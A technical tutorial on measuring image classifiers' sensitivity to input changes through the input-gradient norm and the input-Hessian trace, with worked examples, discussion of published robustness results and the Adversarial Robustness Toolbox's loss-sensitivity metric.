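# Measuring a Classifier's Sensitivity to Input Changes with the Gradient Norm and the Hessian Trace

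## What the input gradient and the input Hessian say about a classifier

The input gradient and the input Hessian are the first and second derivatives of a classifier's loss with respect to its input. Together they describe how quickly the loss rises when the input changes slightly. Researchers use them to study why neural networks change their predictions after alterations that a person can barely see. They usually summarize each with a single number: the gradient's norm (length) and the Hessian's trace. Computing either number requires a trained network, an input and its correct label, but not an attack on the network.

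### Classifiers, losses and attacks

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and assigns it to one of K classes. A neural classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its numerical parameters, to lower a loss that is large when the correct class y has a low probability. The most common loss is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where log is the natural logarithm.

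During training, the weights vary while the data stay fixed. If we instead fix the weights and the label and vary the input x, the loss is a function L(x). This section is about the derivatives of L(x).

A perturbation δ is a change added to the input, and a norm measures its size. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry. A perturbation budget is a limit on the perturbation's size in a given norm. For small images, a common budget is 8/255 in the max norm, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within such a budget and that the network now misclassifies.

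Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect of such tiny changes by showing how they add up over many dimensions. Suppose a score is linear, w·x. The worst perturbation of max norm ε moves every entry by ε in the direction that hurts, so the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The shift grows with n while the max norm stays at ε. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under a perturbation of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. For a neural network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, g, and took a single step, δ = ε·sign(g), an attack called the fast gradient sign method.

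Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Each time, the attacker moves the input a small distance along the sign of the gradient, projects it back into the budget if it has moved outside, and recomputes the gradient at the new position. Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger on ordinary networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 4/255. The network classified 38.0% of images correctly after the single-step attack and 0.5% after seven steps of PGD. The gradient at the starting point was evidently a poor guide to the loss a short distance away because of curvature, which is the change in the gradient from place to place.

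Adversarial training uses the same attack to generate training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as choosing the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss L(x+δ) that any allowed δ can produce. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Their best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 46% under PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Since an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, a measured robust accuracy can only overstate the true one. Among the models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took from the public leaderboard RobustBench, the most robust one on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. It classifies 93.6%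 of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

### The second-order expansion

Close to a given input x, a quadratic function approximates any sufficiently smooth loss:

L(x+δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

Here g is the input gradient, the vector with entries ∂L/∂x_i. Among perturbations δ of Euclidean length r, the first-order term g·δ is largest when δ points along g, where it equals r‖g‖₂.

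H is the input Hessian, the symmetric matrix with entries ∂²L/∂x_i∂x_j. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, so its input Hessian has more than nine million. Its eigenvalues summarize the curvature in 3,072 numbers. A symmetric d × d matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors u_i, which satisfy Hu_i = λ_i u_i, where λ_i is the eigenvalue for u_i. A step of length r along u_i contributes ½λ_i r² to the loss. The loss bends upward in that direction if λ_i is positive and downward if it is negative. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most.

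The trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Divided by d, it is the average curvature over all directions, which is why it governs the average effect of small random noise. The Frobenius norm, ‖H‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, or equivalently of all squared eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of opposite sign cancel in the trace but not in the Frobenius norm, so eigenvalues of 5 and −5 give a trace of 0 and a Frobenius norm of 7.07. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness (2026)* warns of this cancellation for derivatives with respect to the weights, and the arithmetic is the same for derivatives with respect to the input.

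The trace also doesn't show how curvature is distributed across directions. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 10 and 3,071 zeros has the same trace as one with 3,072 eigenvalues of about 0.003, but the first would be far more useful to an attacker who can choose the direction. Real networks seem closer to the first case, since only a few eigenvalues were large in the spectra that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over 100 test images.

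Dropping the gradient and keeping only the curvature can badly underestimate how much an input change raises the loss, although studies of the loss near a minimum in weight space often do this. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the training set is zero, but the gradients of individual examples need not be. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a small example with three copies of the one-dimensional input x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best fit assigns label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel. Moving an input with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232. A published robustness certificate, a formula meant to guarantee a ceiling on the rise, had kept only the higher-order terms and allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than 1/200 of the actual one. The slope at x = 1 is about 0.231 in absolute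 value, and multiplying it by the step of 0.01 gives nearly the whole rise.

Omitting the linear term matters on trained networks too. When Opazo perturbed the last internal layer of five CIFAR-10 networks by a thousandth of that layer's norm, the omitted term was typically about ten times the quadratic term that the certificate kept.

### Derivatives in the input and derivatives in the weights

In much of the literature on neural networks, "the Hessian" means the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) calls its trace the classical measure of flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the weights change. Many researchers connect flatness with good performance on new data. The input Hessian follows the same algebra, but its derivatives are with respect to the input, so it describes sensitivity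 to input changes. Readers therefore need to know which variables were used before they can interpret a published trace.

Rescaling a network's weights shows how the input derivatives differ from the weight derivatives. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) multiplied the weights of one layer of such a network by a positive number α and divided those of the next layer by α. The two factors cancel, so the network computes the same output for every input. The weight gradient and the weight Hessian change, and a suitable α makes the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian arbitrarily large. But g and H do not change, because L(x) is still the same function.

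Changing a network's weights can change the trace of the weight Hessian without changing the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input. For example, if a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, the loss depends only on the product abx. The trace of the weight Hessian is then proportional to a² + b², and the second derivative with respect to the input is proportional to (ab)². Changing the weights from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1 raises a² + b² from 2 to about 100 but leaves (ab)² at 1.

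In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) ran the experiment on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They multiplied the weights and biases of all its convolutional layers by 2, and separately by 0.5. Each of these layers feeds into batch normalisation, which rescales its output to a standard range, so the factor cancels and the predictions stay practically the same.

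| Scaling of the convolutional layers | Top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian | Robust error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.5 | 7,936 | 62.8% |
| none | 1,990 | 62.8% |
| × 2 | 505 | 62.8% |

The eigenvalues change almost exactly as calculus predicts. If multiplying the weights by s leaves the loss unchanged, the weight Hessian is divided by s², which gives top eigenvalues of 7,960 and 498 for the two scaled networks. Measuring robustness by the top weight eigenvalue would therefore give three equally robust networks scores that differ by up to a factor of sixteen. The eigenvalue also fails to order networks that differ in robustness. A network trained with a method designed to find flat minima had an eigenvalue of 5,773 and a robust error of 58.6%, lower than the baseline's.

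Derivatives with respect to the input and the weights are still related. For a first layer with weight matrix W, Petzka and colleagues use the identity W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x, where A is any matrix. Changing the input by Ax therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by WA. But the size of WA depends on the scale of W, which is arbitrary.

The input gradient and the input Hessian both depend on the units of the input. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides g by 255 and H by 65,025, without changing the classifier's decisions. Many pipelines also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation before the network receives the image, and differentiating before or after that step gives different values. Two published values are comparable only if they were computed in the same input units.

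### A two-input example

Logistic regression, in the form that Goodfellow and colleagues used, is simple enough to work out by hand and will serve as a reference example. It computes a score s = w·x + b and predicts +1 when s is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its loss for the true label y is log(1 + exp(−ys)), which is softmax cross-entropy for two classes, with s as the difference between the two logits. Let w = (3, 4), and take a point with true label +1 and score 1, for instance x = (0, 0) with b = 1.

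The probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is dL/ds = −(1 − p) = −0.269. The gradient of the score with respect to x is w, so g = −0.269 × (3, 4) = (−0.81, −1.08). The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so ‖g‖₂ = 0.269 × 5 = 1.34. The minus sign means the loss rises when the input moves in the direction opposite to w.

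The second derivative with respect to the score is p(1 − p) = 0.197. Since the score is linear in x, it adds no curvature, and H is 0.197 times the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Its diagonal entries are 1.77 and 3.15, so the trace is 4.92. The eigenvalues are 4.92, along w, and 0, along (4, −3), a direction in which the score does not change. The trace, the top eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm are equal here because H has only one nonzero eigenvalue and it is positive, but they generally differ.

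The decision boundary is the line s = 0. A step of length r in the direction opposite to w lowers the score by 5r, so the distance to the boundary is 1/5 = 0.20 in the Euclidean norm. In the max norm it is 1/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.14, because a step of ε in both coordinates can lower the score by up to 7ε.

We can also use these values to test the expansion. For the step of 0.20 that reaches the boundary, the first-order term is 1.34 × 0.20 = 0.269 and the second-order term is ½ × 4.92 × 0.04 = 0.098. Adding both to the starting loss gives 0.681. The true loss at the boundary, where both classes have probability ½, is log 2 = 0.693. The quadratic approximation is about 0.012 too low, and without the second-order term it would be 0.111 too low.

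### Loss near a point and decisions within a budget

The gradient g and the Hessian H describe the loss around one input, whereas robustness depends on whether the predicted class changes anywhere within the budget. The logistic point is robust for a Euclidean budget of 0.19 and vulnerable for one of 0.21, although g and H are the same for both. The loss can also rise without a change in the predicted class. A step of 0.10 towards the boundary raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.474, and the classifier still predicts +1.

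With two classes, the prediction is wrong exactly when the cross-entropy loss exceeds log 2. With K > 2 classes, no single threshold separates correct predictions from wrong ones. A loss below log 2 still guarantees a correct prediction, because the true class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one, but a loss between the two allows either. In a ten-class problem, a loss of 1.2 means the true class has probability 0.30. The prediction is then correct if the other nine classes share the rest evenly and wrong if one of them has 0.40.

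Stutz and colleagues observed this gap in practice. Label smoothing, which trains on targets that give some probability to the wrong classes, reduced the loss on adversarial examples late in training. The robust error was only slightly lower, at 61.2% compared with 62.8% for the baseline. Much of the loss was above log 10 ≈ 2.3, where reducing it mostly makes the network less confident in answers that remain wrong.

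The other difficulty is that the derivatives are computed at a single point, whereas the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues define covers every perturbation in the allowed set, including those too large for the quadratic approximation to hold. A network can therefore have a small gradient at one input and still misclassify a nearby input.

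## Measuring the largest first-order change: the gradient norm

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by g·δ. The largest value of this product within a budget ε depends on the norm that defines the budget.

### The dual norm

For a Euclidean (L2) budget ε, g·δ is largest when δ has length ε and points along g. The largest value is ε‖g‖₂, because g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

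A max-norm (L∞) budget lets each entry move independently by up to ε. As with the linear score of Goodfellow and colleagues, the best choice is δ = ε·sign(g), which changes the loss, to first order, by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm. The fast gradient sign attack uses this δ, so it would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear across the budget.

Both are cases of a general result that the largest first-order change is ε‖g‖_*, where the dual norm ‖g‖_* is the largest value of g·u over all vectors u whose norm is at most 1. If the budget uses the p-norm, (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), the dual norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the result in this form and adds that the dual norm appears only because the attacker fits δ to g, so that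 the contributions of the entries add up. Under random noise, the contributions mostly cancel. If each entry moves by +ε or −ε at random, the root-mean-square change is ε‖g‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 gradient whose 3,072 entries all have the same size, the first-order change from the sign attack is √3072 ≈ 55 times as large.

At the logistic point of the first section, g = (−0.81, −1.08), so ‖g‖₁ = 1.88, and a max-norm step of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.188 to first order. The step lowers the score from 1 to 0.3, and the loss actually rises by 0.241 because of curvature. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, prove that each one-step attack comes within an error of order ε² of the largest loss in its budget, which is reassuring only for tiny ε. One can check a particular network by taking the step and comparing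 the actual rise with the predicted one. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Slope*, use this comparison to detect networks with misleading gradients.

### Function, norm and pixel scale

The gradient norm can also be computed for functions other than the loss. The log-probability of the correct class is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so its gradient has the same norm. The probability p_y has the gradient −p_y·g, whose norm is p_y times that of the loss gradient. The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit. At the logistic point, its gradient is w, with length 5, whereas the loss gradient has length 1.34 because it includes an extra factor of 1 − p, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The margin gradient is therefore better suited to estimating whether the decision will change than the loss gradient, which is suited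 to estimating how far the loss will rise.

A single logit is a poor choice of function to differentiate. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes that logit's gradient, but it doesn't change the loss or the differences between logits, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*.

If the gradient norm is meant to predict a rise in loss, it should be the dual of the norm that defines the budget. The choice seems to matter less for ranking networks with the same input size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average L1 and L2 gradient norms were almost exactly proportional across CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. Finlay and colleagues' results roughly agree. In 25 of their CIFAR-10 networks, the largest L1 norm on the test images was between 29 and 40 times the largest L2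 norm. The ratio depends on the input size, so it doesn't apply to larger images.

Pixel units cause more trouble than they should. Switching to a 0–255 scale multiplies the budget by the same 255 that divides g, so the predicted rise in loss stays the same. Here is the conversion for a network whose gradient has an L1 norm of 10 on the 0–1 scale:

| Pixel scale | ‖g‖₁ | Max-norm budget | Predicted rise in loss |
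|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 8/255 = 0.0314 | 0.314 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.0392 | 8 | 0.314 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by 0.2 | 2 | 0.157 | 0.314 |

The last row is a common case. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues normalised their images by a standard deviation of about 0.2 and gave their training strengths in those units, so multiplying the strengths by 0.2 converts them to 0–1 pixel values. If a pipeline divides each colour channel by a different number, no single factor converts the norm, and the entries of g have to be rescaled channel by channel before computing it.

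### Mean, median or maximum

A test set gives one gradient norm per image, and the reported value can depend heavily on how these norms are summarized. Suppose 90 images have a norm of 0.1 and ten have a norm of 20. The median is 0.1, the mean is 2.09 and the maximum is 20. The median describes the typical image, while most of the mean comes from the ten images with large norms.

Finlay and colleagues attach a bound to the mean and another to the maximum. For the worst case, suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz, which means that a change of size ε in the input never changes the loss by more than Lε. Then any perturbation a within the budget satisfies

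loss(x + a) ≤ loss(x) + Lε.

Let R be the mean of ‖g‖_* over the data. The attack then raises the average loss by at most Rε plus a remainder of order ε².

The first bound holds exactly but can be very loose. In the logistic example, L is 5 because the slope approaches ‖w‖₂ for badly misclassified points. For a step of 0.2, this gives an upper bound of 1.313, while the true loss is 0.693. The second bound is tighter, but it includes a remainder of unspecified size. Leaving out the remainder made the estimate for this step 0.111 too low.

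A test set is also not enough to determine L. The largest gradient norm among the test images is only a lower bound on L, because the loss may be steeper between those images. Finlay and colleagues observed a maximum of 85.21 for an undefended 34-layer CIFAR-10 network. Even if that were the true L, the upper bound on the increase in loss would be 8.5 for a Euclidean budget of 0.1, and an increase that large would make almost any prediction wrong.

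The maximum doesn't determine how robust a network is on a typical image either. Two of their adversarially trained networks had maxima of 35.77 and 32.13, about 10% apart, but the median Euclidean distance at which PGD succeeded was 0.18 for the first and 0.30 for the second. It seems safest to report the mean or median together with a high percentile. The images should also be held out from training, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images.

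### Turning a gradient into a distance

Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient gives an estimate of how far the decision boundary is. If m(x) is the margin between the predicted class and one other class, a perturbation of size r lowers it, to first order, by at most r‖∇m(x)‖_*. The margin reaches zero at

r ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖_*.

With more than two classes, the estimated distance is the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient norm over all other classes. The class with the smallest ratio may not be the runner-up. For example, a class that trails by 2 logits with a gradient norm of 4 is at an estimated distance of 0.5, but one that trails by 3 logits with a norm of 10 is at 0.3. For the logistic point, the formula gives the exact Euclidean and max-norm distances, 0.20 and 0.14, because the score is linear.

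The estimate again depends on the choice of function. *FaiR-N* (2020) gives the formula with softmax probabilities instead of logits. At the logistic point, the two probabilities differ by 0.462 and the gradient of their difference has length 1.97, so the estimate is 0.235. Dividing the remaining rise in loss, log 2 − 0.313, by the length of the loss gradient gives 0.283. Both estimates exceed the true distance of 0.20, even though the classifier's boundary is straight, because the slopes of the softmax and the loss change between the point and the boundary. Differences between log-probabilities give the same answer as logits because the softmax denominator cancels.

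The logit margin is also nonlinear in real networks. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary was about half the true distance for points closer than 0.01, and a worse underestimate for points further away. Searching along the gradient direction until the class changed gave a much more accurate distance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares the estimate with DeepFool, an attack that repeats the linear approximation until it reaches the boundary. The two agreed only for very small margins. For larger margins, the estimate could be too large or too small. By contrast, *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports that the estimate was typically accurate for ReLU networks and improved as the number of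 parameters grew from 938 to 6.4 million. But those inputs had only ten dimensions, and the test points lay between two decision boundaries, so they were probably close to one.

### A guarantee needs the gradient throughout a ball

The estimate uses the gradient at x, so it doesn't account for a steeper slope further out. For example, a one-dimensional input t might have the margin m(t) = 1 − t − 10t². At t = 0, the margin is 1 and the slope is −1, so the estimated distance is 1, but the margin actually reaches zero at about t = 0.27.

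Hein and Andriushchenko obtain a guarantee by replacing the gradient at the centre with the largest one in a ball. Let c be the predicted class, and let G_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖_* at any point within distance R of x. The prediction can't change for any perturbation of size up to

α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of (z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / G_j(R) }.

The proof follows the margin along the straight line from x to x + δ. The margin's total change is the integral of the gradient's inner product with δ, and at each point on the line that product is at most ‖δ‖ times the gradient's dual norm. If the line stays inside the ball, the margin falls by at most ‖δ‖·G_j(R), so it stays positive when ‖δ‖ is less than the margin at x divided by G_j(R). The bound is capped at R because G_j(R) limits the gradient only inside the ball. A larger R raises the cap but usually lowers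 the ratio, since a larger ball tends to contain larger gradients, and the best R balances the two effects.

In the one-dimensional example, the steepest slope within R is 1 + 20R. Setting 1/(1 + 20R) equal to R gives R = 0.2, so the prediction is certain to hold for changes up to 0.2. The true distance is 0.27, and the estimate from the slope at the centre was almost four times too large. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the guaranteed distance equals the exact distance.

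Finding the largest gradient in a ball is the hard part. Hein and Andriushchenko derive an upper bound on it for classifiers with Gaussian kernels and for networks with one hidden layer, and they warn that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. They also require continuously differentiable outputs, so their experiments use a smooth version of ReLU.

A bound that covers the whole input space takes less computation. In their one-layer networks, its guarantees averaged between 13% and 69% of the local ones, depending on the dataset and the training method. It fails for deep networks. Finlay and colleagues calculated the usual global bound, a product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, and got values between 10¹² and 10²³. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) keeps the gradient at the centre of the ball and adds a curvature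 term, but computing that term again requires a maximum over the ball.

### Why gradient norms grow with image size

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the effect of a max-norm perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, assuming that the average size of a weight stays fixed as d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this to √d for networks at initialisation. Consider one output unit connected to all d inputs. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of about 1/d to keep the output from growing with d, so a typical weight has size about 1/√d. The L1 norm of the gradient adds up d weights of this size, which gives about d/√d = √d.

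The Euclidean norm of the same gradient doesn't depend on d. But to allow the same change per pixel, the Euclidean budget has to grow as √d, so the predicted change in the output again grows as √d.

In a deep network, we can trace every path from a logit back to an input. At each unit with n incoming connections, a path splits into n. Each connection has an expected squared weight of 2/n, and ReLU blocks half of the paths. These factors multiply to n × 2/n × ½ = 1, so the expected squared length of the logit's gradient doesn't depend on the network's depth or width. If all inputs are connected to the output in statistically the same way, the squared length is spread evenly over the gradient's d entries, so each has a size of about 1/√d.

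The theorem assumes layered ReLU networks, weights with mean zero and the variance just given, no correlation between the weights entering a unit, independence between layers, and ReLUs that switch off half their inputs regardless of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break the variance assumption. So does average pooling, which makes the gradients smaller.

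None of the assumptions about the weights holds after training, so the authors tested trained networks separately. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. The average L1 gradient norm on test images still grew in proportion to √d, or about eightfold from the smallest size to the largest. Accuracy didn't depend on image size.

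The gradient norm doesn't have to grow with image size. The enlarged images contain no new information, and a network that first averaged each block of copied pixels would have the same L1 gradient norm as the small-image network, because each original pixel's gradient would be divided among its copies. Strong adversarial training eliminated the growth but reduced accuracy somewhat. Gradient norms from different image sizes are therefore hard to compare, since a larger norm may reflect the resolution as much as the training.

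*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that the gradient at initialisation is large enough to change the decision of most two-class convolutional networks. With random weights, one gradient step of a fixed Euclidean length flips the prediction with probability at least 0.95, however large the input is. If most entries of x are not close to zero, ‖x‖₂ is about √d, so the step is about 1/√d of the input's length. In general, the perturbation cannot be of smaller order, because even a random linear classifier needs one of that size.

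Their proof resembles the Hein–Andriushchenko argument in reverse. At x, the output's absolute value is at most some constant a, and its gradient has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The formal proof extends this from a continuous path to a single step.

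The result applies only to untrained networks with a fixed number of layers, widths that don't increase much from layer to layer, and an activation function with a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers untrained ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, but its perturbations are larger and it gives no method for finding them.

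### The loss-sensitivity metric in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library of attacks, defences and metrics, includes a ready-made gradient measurement. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define its loss sensitivity as the mean Euclidean norm of the loss gradient over n test inputs:

LS = (1/n) Σ ‖∇L(x_i, y_i)‖₂.

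In the current documentation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics*, the function `loss_sensitivity` takes a classifier, the inputs and their labels and returns this average.

The formula averages gradients of the loss, although the accompanying description presents the metric as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant based on the gradients of the logits. A mean of local slopes can't exceed the steepest one, so the metric can underestimate that constant. The toolbox also cites *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), which defines loss-sensitivity differently, as the L1 norm of the gradient for each training example, averaged over training steps. *A Closer Look* uses this average as a sign of how much the network memorises.

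The Euclidean norm also doesn't give the largest first-order change under a max-norm budget, because the dual of the max norm is the L1 norm. The L1 norm lies between ‖g‖₂ and √d·‖g‖₂, so for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a loss sensitivity of 0.5 (with pixels scaled to 0–1) is consistent with an average first-order rise anywhere from 0.016 to 0.87. The library's classifiers also return the gradient for each input, so the user can compute the L1 norm directly, along with its median and a high percentile across inputs.

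The toolbox has a separate metric, CLEVER, that estimates the largest margin-gradient norm in a ball of radius R around an input. It samples random points in the ball in batches, records the largest norm in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to those maxima. The score is the margin divided by the estimated norm, capped at R. It has the same form as the Hein–Andriushchenko guarantee, but it is not a guarantee, because the random points can miss where the norm is largest.

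## Measuring the average change under random noise: the Hessian trace

Camera sensor noise perturbs an image in a random direction, whereas an attacker chooses the direction. Under random noise, the gradient term averages to zero, so the trace of the input Hessian determines the average rise in loss.

### From Gaussian noise to the trace

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every entry of x. Writing E for the average over many draws of the noise δ, the second-order expansion becomes

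E[L(x+δ)] ≈ L(x) + E[g·δ] + ½ E[δ·Hδ].

The gradient term is Σ g_i E[δ_i], which is zero because each δ_i has mean zero. The curvature term is ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij E[δ_iδ_j]. Different entries of the noise are independent, so E[δ_iδ_j] is zero unless i = j, when it equals σ². Only the diagonal of H remains:

E[L(x+δ)] − L(x) ≈ (σ²/2) tr H.

Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Backpropagation*, give this formula for an arbitrary loss. The usual reference for the calculation is Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, who did it for networks trained on noisy inputs and credited Webb with an earlier version. For a squared error ½(y − t)², with output y and target t, the trace is

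tr H = Σ_i [(∂y/∂x_i)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂x_i²].

Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in front of the second-derivative part. This factor doesn't follow from the expansion and looks like a slip.

The derivation requires only that the noise have zero mean, equal variances and no correlation between entries, so the noise need not be Gaussian. For example, uniform noise between −a and a has variance a²/3, so it raises the average loss by about (a²/6) tr H. If the variances differ or the entries are correlated, the rise is about ½ tr(ΣH), where Σ is the noise's covariance matrix. If a sensor's noise is uncorrelated but stronger in the blue channel, this is a weighted trace that gives the blue entries more weight.

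For a perturbation of fixed length r in a random direction, write δ = ru, where u is a random unit vector. The d squared entries of u add up to 1, so each averages 1/d by symmetry, and the products of different entries average zero. The average change is

r² tr H / (2d).

The two formulas agree when r = σ√d, which is the typical length of Gaussian noise in d dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, a noise length of 0.5 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

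At the logistic point of the first section, tr H is 4.92, so noise with σ = 0.1 should raise the average loss by 0.0246. The actual average rise is 0.0243. The loss change from a single draw varies far more, because the gradient term averages to zero but has a standard deviation of σ‖g‖₂ = 0.134, more than five times the average rise. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) describes similar limits for the trace of a weight Hessian, which gives the mean quadratic effect of small random changes but not the gradient term, the worst direction or the accuracy.

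The expansion also assumes that the loss is smooth on the scale of the noise, but ReLU units have a kink at zero. If noise makes a unit's input normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the unit's average output is μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s), where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. For μ = −0.1 and s = 0.1, the average output is 0.008. Without noise, the unit's output and all its derivatives are zero, so the derivatives there can't be used to predict this increase.

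*Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) uses this formula to calculate the exact mean output of a network with one hidden ReLU layer, then evaluates the loss at that mean. Because common losses are convex in the output, this gives a lower bound on the mean loss, but the bound can miss the effect of the noise entirely. In the logistic example, the noise raises the mean loss from 0.313 to 0.338, but the mean score stays at 1, so the bound stays at 0.313.

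### Trace, top eigenvalue and Frobenius norm

The average over random directions can be small even when the loss curves sharply in a few of them. For example, if d = 3,072 and the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue is 100, a random step of length 0.5 changes the loss by 0.25 × 100 / 6,144 ≈ 0.004 on average. A step of the same length along the eigenvector has a curvature term of ½ × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5, which is 3,072 times as large. The table compares this Hessian with three others for the same step length.

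| Nonzero eigenvalues | tr H | Top eigenvalue | ‖H‖_F | Average change | Largest curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.004 | 12.5 |
| 3,072 of 0.033 | 100 | 0.033 | 1.8 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 50 and −50 | 0 | 50 | 70.7 | 0 | 6.25 |
| one of −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | −0.004 | 0 |

The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the top eigenvalue, so ½‖H‖_F r² is an upper bound on the largest curvature term. This bound can be far too high, either because the curvature is spread over many directions or because it is negative.

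Under Gaussian noise, the curvature term has a mean of (σ²/2) tr H and a standard deviation of σ²‖H‖_F/√2, so the Frobenius norm determines how much the term varies around its mean for a given σ. With eigenvalues of 50 and −50 and σ = 0.009, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.004.

The gradient already points partly along the top eigenvector, so an attacker doesn't have to search for that direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found an average of 0.43 for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. At a cosine of 0.43, a gradient step of length 0.5 on the Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 has a curvature term of 0.43² × 12.5 ≈ 2.3, more than 500 times the average for a random direction.

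### Cancellation and the trace of H squared

If the Hessian's eigenvalues are 50 and −50, its trace is zero. This correctly predicts that random noise won't change the loss on average, because the rises along one eigenvector offset the falls along the other. An attacker can still increase the loss by moving the input in the direction in which the loss rises.

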